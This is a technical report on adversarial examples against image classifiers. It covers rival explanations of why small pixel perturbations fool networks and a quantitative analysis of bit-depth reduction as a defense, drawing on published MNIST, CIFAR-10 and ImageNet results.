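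Each pixel contributes only 0.0075 on average. If the signs were random, most of these contributions would cancel. If every weight had a magnitude of exactly 0.05, the typical total would be √784 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.21, which is 28 times smaller than when every contribution has the same sign. This would explain why random noise usually does far less harm than an attack of the same size. This ratio equals the square root of the number of pixel values, so it rises to 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values (own arithmetic).

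A change of 5.9 is roughly enough to overturn a confident prediction. When Hummel and colleagues used FGSM at ε = 0.15 to turn a "7" into a "1", the log-odds of the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)), fell from 6.6 to −0.9 or lower, a change of at least 7.5 (own arithmetic).

Clipping makes the actual total perturbation smaller on MNIST, where most pixels are black. Podder and Ghosh report a signal-to-noise ratio for their MNIST attack, which is consistent with 59% of the pixels changing by the full 0.1 and the rest not changing (own arithmetic).

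The sum above relies on a linear approximation of the network over the whole box, which becomes less accurate as the box grows. For example, once the changes are large enough, a max-pooling layer passes on the value of a different pixel. The gradient at the original image then no longer applies, but it is the only one FGSM uses. At ε = 0.02, accuracy under the two attacks differs by 0.09 points. At ε = 0.15, PGD causes errors on at least 2,773 test images on which FGSM fails.

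The accuracy gap between the two attacks, in percentage points, narrows again at ε = 0.30 only because both already fool the network on almost every image. PGD's advantage keeps growing when measured in budget. FGSM needs about 11% more budget to match PGD's result at ε = 0.05, 19% more at 0.10, 29% more at 0.15, and 42% more at 0.20 (own arithmetic, by interpolation between the measured budgets). One would expect this pattern if the network is nearly linear close to the image and more curved farther away.

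Coordinated changes also explain how accuracy can fall below chance. If a perturbation only destroyed the information in a digit, the network would have to guess and would be right about 10% of the time. An attacker who raises the loss on the correct label instead pushes the image into a wrong class, and the network of Hummel and colleagues was right on only 6.02% of images at ε = 0.20. *Trans-defense* (2025) reports accuracies of 9.67% and 10.87% under PGD for two undefended MNIST networks that classified about 99% of clean images correctly. Both are close to chance, but a stronger attack or a larger budget would probably have lowered them further, since Chen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.00%.

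### Rival accounts of why the distances are so short

The sum explains how an attacker uses a network's weights, but not why training produces weights that leave so many images close to being misclassified when the data would allow much larger distances. Salvatore and colleagues write that researchers have reached no consensus on this.

#### Local linearity

The oldest explanation still in use comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which argues that networks behave too much like linear functions of a very large number of inputs. If so, a single step along the signs of the gradient should greatly reduce accuracy, and it does. On the network of Hummel and colleagues, FGSM, which takes one such step, causes 91% of the accuracy loss that PGD causes at ε = 0.02 and 58% at ε = 0.15 (own calculation).

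Salvatore and colleagues base an objection on the remaining 42% at ε = 0.15. They argue that linearity does not easily explain why iterative attacks beat single-step ones, so curvature must matter too. This seems right for large budgets on MNIST, but it matters less for photographs, where a step of one or two gray levels already causes most of the accuracy loss.

Another objection is that linearity alone does not make a classifier fragile. Salvatore and colleagues credit Tanay and Griffin (2016) with several arguments to this effect, and with an alternative in which the decision boundary is tilted, so that it passes close to the images along directions in which the data hardly vary. A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose images have two pixels, a and b. In one class a is 0.8, in the other it is 0.2, and b always stays within 0.01 of 0.5. Compare two linear scores, with a positive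 score meaning the first class:

- 2(a − 0.5)
- 2(a − 0.5) + 20(b − 0.5)

Both functions classify every image correctly, and both give a score of 0.6 to an image with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. To bring the first score to zero, an attacker has to change a by 0.30. Changing both pixels by 0.027 is enough for the second. The large weight on b does not reduce clean accuracy, so little in ordinary training would remove it. Both functions are linear, yet the second can be attacked with a perturbation one-eleventh the size, so linearity can explain only part of the vulnerability.

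#### Predictive but fragile features

In the example, b carries no information about the class, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the fragile patterns in real images often carry some. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) summarizes the argument as saying that networks rely on patterns that predict the label on clean data but do not survive small perturbations. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, including ones too faint for people to see.

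The main evidence is a training experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered images until a network gave them a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. For example, a picture of a dog might be perturbed toward "cat" and labeled "cat". Such a training set looks mislabeled to a person, yet the new network classified clean images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained something that also predicts the class in ordinary pictures. This is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples only exploit random flaws in one network.

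If this account is right, a network forced to ignore fragile patterns should also lose some clean accuracy. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 figures that Chen and colleagues list, which are 95.01% with natural training and 87.25% with adversarial training.

Salvatore and colleagues object that accepting fragile features is a retreat from making machine vision resemble human vision, but this objection is about goals and doesn't affect whether the account is true. They also object that robust networks do more than ignore particular features, because the whole set of images that such a network assigns to a class changes shape. The account doesn't explain this change, though the change doesn't contradict it.

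The account also doesn't explain what happens inside the network, since it describes only patterns in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose superposition as the mechanism. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap and activating one feature slightly activates others. On ordinary images, few features are active at once and this interference stays small. But an attacker can activate many features a little, so that their effects on a target feature add up, just as the effects of small pixel changes do in the pixel sum.

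Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence for real networks was only indirect, because nobody can yet control how much superposition a real network has. They studied ResNet-18 networks trained for ImageNet using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks' features overlap less. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 features were active for clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD.

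The jump under PGD fits the idea that an iterative attack exploits interference deep in the network. The FGSM figure fits less well, because a single step can also fool ImageNet networks, yet here it hardly changed the number of active features. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot measure how much superposition contributes in real networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that it complements the older explanations.

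Elimadi tried to connect superposition with fragile features. He gave toy networks of the same size 30 strong features, scaled by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested, while the ordinarily trained networks dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is exact, but the experiment's design made that likely. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, or about 1 in these data, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2 (own arithmetic). The attacker could change any weak feature by several times its size, so keeping one had little value under attack. Elimadi also notes that his networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify images, and that his version of fragile features is an approximation.

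#### High-dimensional geometry

A third group of explanations is based on the number of dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues summarize this work, including *Adversarial Spheres* by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), as the view that adversarial examples are inevitable with high-dimensional data or inputs, or with any nonzero error rate. Roughly, almost every point in a high-dimensional space lies close to the edge of any sizable region, so even a small set of errors is close to almost every point.

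The number of input dimensions cannot fully explain how far accuracy falls, because it is the same for every classifier of a given dataset. All CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, but the robust accuracies of the networks that Salvatore and colleagues compare range from 0% to more than 71% at ε = 8/255, so some difference between the networks must also matter.

Salvatore and colleagues propose that it is the dimension of a class as the network sees it. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs, including meaningless ones, to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from images of random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then compute the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions and estimate the dimension with the participation ratio:

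(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 1 if all of the variation lies along one direction and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction of CIFAR-10 image space. Real CIFAR-10 images of one class have a ratio of about 10. The inputs that the undefended WideResNet confidently assigns to one class have a ratio of about 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a cat picture is always near an input that the network confidently classifies as a truck.

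Their main evidence is that, among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds. The most robust had a ratio of about 250, still far above that of real images. Some samples from these networks looked like recognizable horses, dogs or deer, while those from the undefended network looked like noise. The same relation between dimension and robust accuracy appeared on ImageNet.

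Two things weaken the case that high dimension causes short distances. Salvatore and colleagues show how this could happen with a model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid in CIFAR-10 image space. Raising the ellipsoid's dimension to the maximum lowers its expected squared distance from a random point from about 500 to about 50. But a perturbation of 8/255 in every pixel value has a squared length of only 3 (own arithmetic), so even the closest ellipsoid would be about four times as far away as the attack can reach. The model also does not explain why the distances they measured on real networks shrink toward zero.

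The sampling method may also produce part of the result. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confidently classify a noise image as a truck, the samples stay almost identical to the starting noise and have nearly the same dimension. Short distances would then cause the high participation ratio rather than result from it. The correlation across the 18 networks is compatible with either direction of causation. Lowering the dimension directly, without adversarial training, would be a better test.

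## What bit-depth reduction does to a perturbation

Small pixel changes fool an undefended network because they add up. Bit-depth reduction is an attempt to erase them before the image reaches the network. With b bits, it replaces each pixel value x between 0 and 1 with

T(x) = round((2^b − 1)x) / (2^b − 1)

To reduce a pixel value to b bits, the code multiplies it by 2^b − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2^b − 1. With 2 bits the possible results are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so a value of 0.55 becomes 2/3. The output stays on the [0, 1] scale, so the classifier needs no changes, although any normalization has to come after the rounding. In color images, the code rounds the red, green and blue values separately.

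| Bits b | Levels | Spacing Δ | Δ in gray levels | Half of Δ in gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0000 | 255.0 | 127.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3333 | 85.0 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.1429 | 36.4 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0667 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0323 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.0159 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.0079 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0039 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The last row leaves a stored 8-bit image unchanged. Chen and colleagues write the formula for any number of levels k, with k − 1 in place of 2^b − 1, which also allows settings such as three levels. Rounding to 3 bits is still used as a comparison defense, for example in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026).

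### The argument from fewer choices

Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi argued in *Feature Squeezing* that images carry more detail than a classifier needs and that the excess gives an attacker more ways to construct adversarial examples. Rounding merges many different images into one, which leaves the attacker fewer to choose from. At 1 bit per channel, a grayscale pixel has 2 possible values instead of 256, and a color pixel has 8 instead of about 16.8 million. People can still read a digit in pure black and white, and they can hardly tell a photograph with 4 bits per color channel from the 8-bit original.

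This counts all possible images, but an attacker with a perturbation budget can reach only those close to one particular picture. The number of different rounded images within that budget matters more, and it depends on the picture's pixel values. *Feature Squeezing* gives the extreme case of an image whose pixels are all near 0.5. The image looks plain gray before rounding, but an attacker can make it round to any 1-bit image by setting each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. Xu, Evans and Qi therefore used rounding in a detector that compares the network's predictions before and after rounding, and did not recommend rounding alone.

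### One pixel at a time

A rounding threshold lies halfway between each pair of neighboring levels. At 4 bits, the levels are 0, 17, 34, 51 and so on, on the 0–255 scale, and the thresholds are 8.5, 25.5, 42.5, 59.5 and so on. An attacker with a budget of 8 gray levels can raise a pixel from 50 to 58, but both values round to 51, so the change vanishes. If the attacker instead raises a pixel from 55 to 63, its rounded value goes from 51 to 68, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 17.

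A perturbation of at most ε cannot change the rounded value of a pixel that is farther than ε from every threshold. If a pixel does cross a threshold, its rounded value changes by at least Δ. If ε is less than Δ, the change is exactly Δ, because the thresholds are Δ apart and the pixel can cross only one.

A perturbation smaller than the spacing can survive rounding. *Feature Distillation* (2018) makes the same point about JPEG compression, which rounds frequency components of the image instead of pixels. A component that the attacker pushes over a threshold gets a larger error than the perturbation itself. Even when the budget is below half the spacing, rounding is certain to remove the perturbation only from values close enough to a level. In the 4-bit example, the 17 whole-number values from 43 to 59 round to 51. An upward change of 8 pushes eight of them over a threshold, a downward change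 of 8 pushes another eight, and only 51 itself still rounds to 51 after either change (own arithmetic).

The three-pixel classifier, with weights (2, −1, 1.5), shows both results. FGSM at ε = 0.15 had made the scores of both images negative, so both predictions were wrong. 1-bit rounding has only one threshold, at 0.5.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pixels after rounding | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
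| Score of the rounded clean image | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attacked pixels | (0.00, 0.85, 0.55) | (0.05, 0.85, 0.45) |
| Attacked score without rounding | −0.025 | −0.075 |
| Attacked pixels after rounding | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Attacked score after rounding | 0.5 | −1 |

Rounding makes the clean and attacked versions of image A identical, but it makes image B's score worse. The attack lowered B's third pixel from 0.60 to 0.45, just past the threshold, and rounding turned that into a drop from 1 to 0. The score is now much further on the wrong side than it was without the defense.

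With 2 bits, the same attack succeeds on both images. After rounding, the attacked score is 0 for image A and −0.5 for image B, so neither is positive.

### The average push stays the same

Across the two images, the attack moved six pixel values by 0.15 each, or 0.9 in total. One-bit rounding replaced these changes with a single change of 1. For evenly spread pixel values, the two totals are equal on average (own derivation).

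Suppose the attacker raises a value by ε, with ε smaller than Δ. The value crosses a threshold only if it started less than ε below one. If the values are evenly spread between thresholds, this is true of a fraction ε/Δ of them. Each of these changes by Δ and the rest do not change, so

mean change after rounding = (ε/Δ) × Δ + (1 − ε/Δ) × 0 = ε

The same holds for a downward change. Coarser rounding makes crossings rarer, but each crossing becomes larger in the same proportion.

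A lemma in *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices* (2018), a work on signal recovery, supports the result formally. By the lemma, adding a random number drawn evenly from zero to one step, then rounding down to a multiple of the step, returns the original value on average. For example, a value 30% of the way from one level to the next ends up on the upper level 30% of the time. In the attack, the even spread of pixel values takes the place of the random number. Because the lemma holds for every value, rounding also preserves the mean change when the budget exceeds Δ and when pixels move by different amounts, as they do under PGD.

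The table gives the derived values for a budget of 8/255. The root-mean-square change, √(εΔ), measures the typical size of the perturbation regardless of direction.

| Bits | Share of values that change level | Size of each change, gray levels | Mean change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 8.2 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 47% | 17.0 | 8 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 22% | 36.4 | 8 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 9% | 85.0 | 8 | 26.1 |
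| 1 | 3% | 255.0 | 8 | 45.2 |

Rounding therefore makes the perturbation more uneven and, in root-mean-square terms, larger. The average change in the attacker's chosen direction stays the same, and the shift in a linear score depends almost entirely on this average. With 3,072 pixel values and weights of equal magnitude, the random variation from rounding is about 2% of the total shift at 4 bits and 3% at 3 bits, if the values are independent (own arithmetic).

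Neighboring pixels in real images often have similar values, so they are not independent. In a flat patch of sky, nearly all of them cross a threshold together or nearly none do, so the randomness cancels less than in this estimate. Addepalli and colleagues describe plain rounding as adding noise whose pattern depends on the local brightness, and they consider this correlated noise closer to an adversarial perturbation than random noise is. Their method adds uniform random noise before rounding, so a pixel's chance of being rounded to a given level falls off gradually instead of changing abruptly at a threshold.

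#### Where the calculation falls short

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured how rounding inside a network, rather than at its input, changes the size of a perturbation. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images at budgets from 1 to 8 gray levels and measured the relative distance between the clean and attacked outputs of the first convolutional layer, with and without rounding those outputs to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the distance at small budgets but increased it at budgets above about 3 gray levels.

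The increase at larger budgets fits the derivation, but the reduction at smaller budgets does not, because evenly spread values would give a larger distance at every budget below Δ. A likely reason is that many outputs of such a layer lie close to zero, which is itself a quantization level, and small changes cannot move them to the first threshold.

Tests on whole networks pose a greater difficulty. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, with static PGD at 3/255. Accuracy on a set of photographs fell from 94.89% to 0.00%, but with three-level rounding, accuracy under the same attack was 80.08%. Three-level rounding spaces the allowed values 127.5 gray levels apart, so a shift of 3 gray levels would move only 2.4% of evenly spread values across a threshold. The average shift after rounding would still be 3 gray levels,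 so a linear classifier should have gained almost nothing.

The network's response is evidently far from linear here. Three-level rounding moves evenly spread clean pixels by a root-mean-square distance of 37 gray levels, twelve times the attack budget (own arithmetic). The attacker computed the gradient at the unrounded image, and its signs probably no longer match those of the gradient at the rounded image. If so, the few pixels that jump by half the brightness range may act more like scattered noise than a coordinated attack. If this explanation is right, the recovery depends on the attacker having targeted the unrounded image. The average push remains a good reason to doubt that rounding removes an attack, but it can't be used to predict how much accuracy rounding restores.

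### Why MNIST is different

The derivation holds only if pixel values are spread evenly between thresholds. But most MNIST pixels are near black or near white, and a histogram by Chen and colleagues shows very few values around the 1-bit threshold of 0.5.

*Feature Squeezing* shows that even a large change of 0.30 in either direction cannot alter the 1-bit value of a pixel that started below 0.20 or at 0.80 and above. At ε = 0.15, the safe ranges widen to below 0.35 and to 0.65 and above. More generally, if every pixel lies within a distance r of some level, and Δ is the spacing between levels, rounding removes the whole perturbation whenever r + ε is less than Δ/2.

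Photographs can't meet this condition at useful settings. With 4 bits and a budget of 8/255, every pixel would have to lie within half a gray level of one of the 16 quantized values. Stored pixels are whole numbers, so they would have to match those values exactly. With 3 bits, the allowed distance is about 10 gray levels, but pixels can lie up to 18 gray levels from the nearest quantized value (own arithmetic).

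#### Counting the possible outcomes

Chen and colleagues measured how far real images are from this condition by counting outcomes. For each pixel i, let Cᵢ be the set of codes, or levels, to which the pixel could round after some change within the budget. A safe pixel has one member in its set. Since an L∞ attacker can choose every pixel's change separately, the number of different rounded images within reach is the product |C₁| × |C₂| × … × |C_d|, where d is the number of pixels. To compare datasets, Chen and colleagues used

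h = (1/d) log_k(|C₁| × |C₂| × … × |C_d|)

where k is the number of codes. The measure h is 0 if no pixel can change and 1 if every pixel can take every code.

For MNIST with two codes, the median of h is about 0.06. Multiplying by 784 pixels gives 47, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. The paper gives 47 as the number of outcomes itself, but this must be a slip, because the formula gives 2^47, or about 1.4 × 10^14. The next sentence correctly gives 47 as the number of pixels that can change in the median case. Each of them can round to black or white, which doubles the number of outcomes 47 times.

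Other counts in the same paper, made for a robustness certificate, confirm that there are far more than 47 outcomes and show how quickly the number grows with the budget.

| Budget ε on MNIST | Outcome limit | Share of test images above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2^30 | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 2^30 | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 2^26 | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 2^25 | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 2^25 | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 2^25 | 95.67% |

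At ε = 0.10, nearly every image has at most 30 pixels that can change. At ε = 0.15, most images still have at most 26, so the median of 47 must come from a larger budget, probably the 0.3 that Chen and colleagues used for their MNIST attacks.

If so, rounding does reduce the total change an attacker can make to an MNIST image. Without rounding, changes of 0.3 in all 784 pixels add up to 235. With rounding, the attacker can change 47 pixels by 1 each, a total of 47, or one-fifth as much (own arithmetic). But each of these changes is as large as a pixel allows, and the attacker can choose which ones to make. They probably fall mostly on the gray edges of pen strokes, where they make a line thicker or thinner.

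The count is much larger on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues used 300 color codes for this dataset, chosen from the most frequent colors in the training images, and the median of h was about 0.27. With 1,024 pixels, this gives about 300^276 outcomes, a number with 684 digits. Each pixel can reach a geometric mean of between four and five of the 300 colors, compared with 1.04 of the two codes on MNIST (own arithmetic). This is not a direct count for bit-depth reduction, because the codes represent whole colors and bit-depth reduction rounds each channel separately.

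Codes chosen to fit the data can separate classes that rounding merges. In an invented example from Chen and colleagues, each image is a single pixel, with values near 0.6 for one class and near 1 for the other. One-bit rounding sends both classes to 1, while codes at 0.6 and 1 would keep them apart. Chen and colleagues found no such gaps in real photographs. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colors, which form no clearly separate clusters when plotted. The colors are densest along the line of grays, so their method picked codes there, and these codes represent stronger colors badly.

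### Choosing the number of bits

A defender wants levels far enough apart that few pixels can cross a threshold, but close enough that the network still recognizes the picture. Chen and colleagues measured how well naturally trained networks meet the second requirement. We calculated the share of values that change level from the even-spread formula, using a budget of 2/255.

| Bits | Values that change level at 2/255 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, ImageNet subset |
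|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 38.30% | 61.91% | 50.80% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 83.66% | 95.06% | 88.10% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 92.71% | 97.15% | 92.80% |
| 5 | 24.3% | 94.40% | 97.34% | 94.40% |
| 8 (no reduction) | 100% | 95.01% | 97.35% | 94.50% |

On CIFAR-10, going from 4 bits to 3 halves the share of values that change level but lowers clean accuracy by nine points. On traffic signs, the same step lowers it by only about two points, perhaps because the signs consist mostly of large areas in a few strong colors. On MNIST, even 1-bit rounding lowers clean accuracy only from 99.17% to 98.76%. The same rounding lowers it from 91.18% to 77.18% on Fashion-MNIST, which has more intermediate grays.

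*Feature Squeezing* reports similar drops in accuracy for a different CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy on clean images fell from 94.84% to 94.55% at 5 bits and 93.11% at 4 bits. The paper describes 4 bits as a reasonable compromise for color images.

These losses are small compared with the changes rounding makes to the pixels. Rounding to 3 bits changes evenly spread values by a root-mean-square 10.5 gray levels (own arithmetic), yet the CIFAR-10 network of Chen and colleagues still labels 83.66% of clean images correctly. PGD fooled the same network on almost every image with changes of at most 2 gray levels because, unlike rounding, it coordinates its changes across pixels.

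Chen and colleagues argue that no choice of levels can avoid the conflict on complex images. In their simplest illustration, an image is again a single pixel, whose range is divided into many narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. If there are far fewer levels than stripes, each level covers stripes of both classes and accuracy falls. If there are about as many levels as stripes, a small change can move the pixel to a level of the other class. They extend this to real networks by noting that an undefended network mislabels some inputs very close to nearly every image. When rounding is fine enough to preserve accuracy, the attacker can still reach many different rounded images, and the network is likely to mislabel one of them.

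The last step is plausible but not a proof, since the network could classify all the rounded images within reach correctly even if it misclassifies unrounded ones nearby. The stripes also describe the network's labels better than the data, because the distances Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes are far too large for the classes themselves to alternate so finely.

Some of the accuracy loss also occurs because the network never trained on rounded images, which evidently still contain most of the information a classifier needs. When Chen and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network on such images, its clean accuracy rose from 38.30% to 80.38% at 1 bit and from 83.66% to 92.27% at 3 bits.

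The best number of levels therefore depends on the network as well as on the images. Without retraining on rounded images, the DINOv2 network that Belousov and colleagues tested had 85.85% clean accuracy with three levels per channel and 61.86% with two. Its accuracy with three levels was higher than the CIFAR-10 network's with eight before retraining. Larger photographs probably help, because an object's outline can remain visible across many pixels even when each pixel has lost most of its detail.

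## Testing the defense against attacks made without knowledge of it

Rounding to a suitable number of levels reduces clean accuracy only slightly. The easiest test of how well it counters attacks uses a static attacker, who ignores the rounding. In published results, the share of attacked images that rounding restores to the correct class ranges from nearly all on MNIST to almost none on photographs. The type of attack and the number of levels explain much of this variation, and faults in the tests probably explain some of the rest.

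### How to run the test

1. Measure clean accuracy twice, without rounding and with it.
2. Run FGSM or PGD on the bare network and save the attacked images with 8 bits per value.
3. Classify the saved images without rounding, which gives the accuracy under attack.
4. Round the same saved images to b bits, apply any normalization, and classify them again.

*Feature Squeezing* rounds adversarial images to 8 bits before applying the defense. Without this step, a tester would credit the defense with removing fractions of a gray level that saving the image to an ordinary file would remove anyway.

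Clean accuracy after rounding sets a rough ceiling on accuracy under attack. If rounding removed every perturbation, each attacked image would become identical to the rounded clean image, and the network would score the same on both sets. At 1 bit, the CIFAR-10 network of Chen and colleagues labels only 38.30% of clean images correctly, so it would mislabel most attacked images even with every perturbation removed. Low accuracy on rounded attacked images can therefore mean that the perturbations survived or that the network classifies rounded images poorly, and the clean accuracy is needed to tell which.

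It also helps to count separately the errors that rounding corrects and the errors it causes, because the change in accuracy measures only the difference between them.

### Three datasets, eleven attacks

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) still has the most complete set of static results. For each dataset, Xu, Evans and Qi took the first 100 test images that the network classified correctly and ran up to eleven attacks on them. The table shows three of these: FGSM, the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start), and an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that searches for the smallest L∞ change that produces a chosen wrong label.

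| Dataset and rounding | Attack | Largest change, gray levels | Accuracy without rounding | Accuracy with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 bit | FGSM | 77 | 54% | 92% |
| MNIST, 1 bit | Basic iterative | 77 | 9% | 87% |
| MNIST, 1 bit | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 64 | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | FGSM | 4 | 15% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | Basic iterative | 2 | 8% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 3 | 0% | 69% |
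| ImageNet, 4 bits | FGSM | 2 | 1% | 5% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | Basic iterative | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 1.5 | 0% | 66% |

On MNIST, rounding pixels to 1 bit barely lowers clean accuracy, from 99.43% to 99.33% on the full test set. With rounding, accuracy on all 10,000 test images was 93.03% under FGSM at ε = 0.3, close to the 92% from the small sample. Under PGD at ε = 0.4, it was 87.60%. Rounding restores this much accuracy because few MNIST pixels lie near the 1-bit threshold. Accuracy would have to collapse soon after ε = 0.5, where even a black pixel can cross that threshold.

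Bit-depth reduction weakens the two gradient-sign attacks much less on photographs. With 100 images per attack, the gain under FGSM on CIFAR-10 was six images, and the gain under each attack on ImageNet was four. Rounding to 4 bits lowered clean accuracy by less than two points on CIFAR-10 and from 69.70% to 68.00% on ImageNet. Since the network can still classify rounded clean images, the small gains show that the attacks mostly survive rounding. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* reports accuracies of about 20% under FGSM and 10% under PGD for networks protected by JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction. If those attacks were made without knowledge of the preprocessing, these figures agree with the CIFAR-10 results.

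Finer rounding restored even less accuracy. With 5 bits, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17% under FGSM and 13% under the basic iterative method. When the four results are put in order, accuracy appears to depend on how far rounding moves pixel values relative to the size of the perturbation. For evenly spread pixel values, the root-mean-square distance is Δ/√12, or 2.4 gray levels at 5 bits and 4.9 at 4 bits. The table shows this distance divided by the size of the perturbation, as calculated for this report.

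| Attack and rounding, CIFAR-10 | Rounding error divided by perturbation | Net share of fooled images repaired |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 5 bits | 0.6 | 2% |
| Basic iterative, 5 bits | 1.2 | 5% |
| FGSM, 4 bits | 1.2 | 7% |
| Basic iterative, 4 bits | 2.4 | 23% |

Rounding repairs more images when it disturbs them more relative to the attack. The DINOv2 result of Belousov and colleagues fits this pattern, since three-level rounding had a disturbance-to-attack ratio of about 12 and restored 84% of the clean accuracy. This supports the idea that rounding's success against static attacks depends on the attacker having targeted the unrounded image.

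The ImageNet rows do not fit this pattern. For the basic iterative method, the ratio is 4.8, but rounding repaired only 4% of the images. The ImageNet network was a MobileNet, a small model designed for phones, and it may be more sensitive than the CIFAR-10 network to the perturbation that remains after rounding.

### Why the more expensive attack is easier to undo

The Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack took 225 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, versus 0.02 for FGSM, and always fooled the undefended network. Rounding pixel values to 4 bits then restored the correct label for 69% of its images. The results differ because the attacks have different goals. FGSM and PGD raise the loss as far as they can within a fixed limit on pixel changes. Carlini and Wagner's method chooses a wrong label and lowers the limit on the largest pixel change until it can no longer find an image that gets that label.

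In the three-pixel classifier, a minimal attack on image A would stop at a budget of about 0.145, where the score has just turned negative, at −0.0025. An attack with a fixed budget of 0.30 would continue to −0.4. A disturbance that happens to raise the score by 0.1 restores the correct label in the first case but not in the second (own example). Rounding is such a disturbance, so it can undo a perturbation that ends just past the decision boundary. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) also attributes the success of its defense partly to the attack being designed to change the image as little as possible, although its results there are for a median filter.

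The numbers only partly fit this account. *Feature Squeezing* suggests that larger changes to the image may explain why its filters work poorly against FGSM and the basic iterative method. Its own measurements contradict this for the iterative method on CIFAR-10. That method's largest change was 0.008, against 0.012 for Carlini-Wagner L∞, and its perturbation was also smaller overall, with an L2 norm of 0.368 against 0.446. The Carlini-Wagner images were not barely misclassified either. Xu, Evans and Qi had tuned the attacks to produce confident errors, and the network misclassified these images with an average confidence of 98.22%.

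A more likely explanation is that the attacks lower the correct label's probability by different amounts. A Carlini-Wagner attack only needs to put another label ahead by a set margin, and can leave the correct one in second place. If the wrong label has 98.22% confidence, the correct label can still have up to 1.78%, a log-odds of −4, which a moderate disturbance could reverse. An iterative cross-entropy attack keeps pushing that probability down for as long as it runs, and can make it many times lower. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on rounded images, but a test would only require recording the correct label's score before and after rounding.

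The other attacks in the same experiment gave an even wider range of results. Rounding to 4 bits raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 0% to 84% against a Carlini-Wagner attack that minimizes the L2 norm, and from 2% to 72% against DeepFool, which also seeks a minimal change. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack that changes as few pixels as possible, accuracy reached only 7% or 10%, depending on the target label. This attack changes some pixels by more than half the brightness range, or about ten levels at 4 bits, which is too much for rounding to remove.

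Bit-depth reduction raises average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across all eleven attacks from 2.27% to 44.82%. Six of the eleven are Carlini-Wagner attacks, so this average is a poor guide to FGSM and PGD, for which the same rounding left accuracy below 30%. A single recovery figure for bit-depth reduction can therefore mislead if the attack isn't named.

### Using the rounding to detect attacks

In the detector that Xu, Evans and Qi built around rounding, the network produces one list of class probabilities for the image as it arrives and another for the filtered image. The detector then computes a score:

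score = ‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖₁

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if the network is certain of one label before filtering and of another afterwards. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the image. *Feature Squeezing* sets the threshold so that the detector rejects at most 5% of the clean images used for calibration, which requires no adversarial examples. With several filters, the detector uses the highest score.

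The best combination for CIFAR-10 used 5-bit rounding, a 2 × 2 median filter and a second smoothing filter. It caught 84.5% of successful attacks and wrongly rejected 4.93% of clean images.

| Attack, CIFAR-10 | Caught with 4-bit rounding alone | Caught with three filters |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 20.8% |
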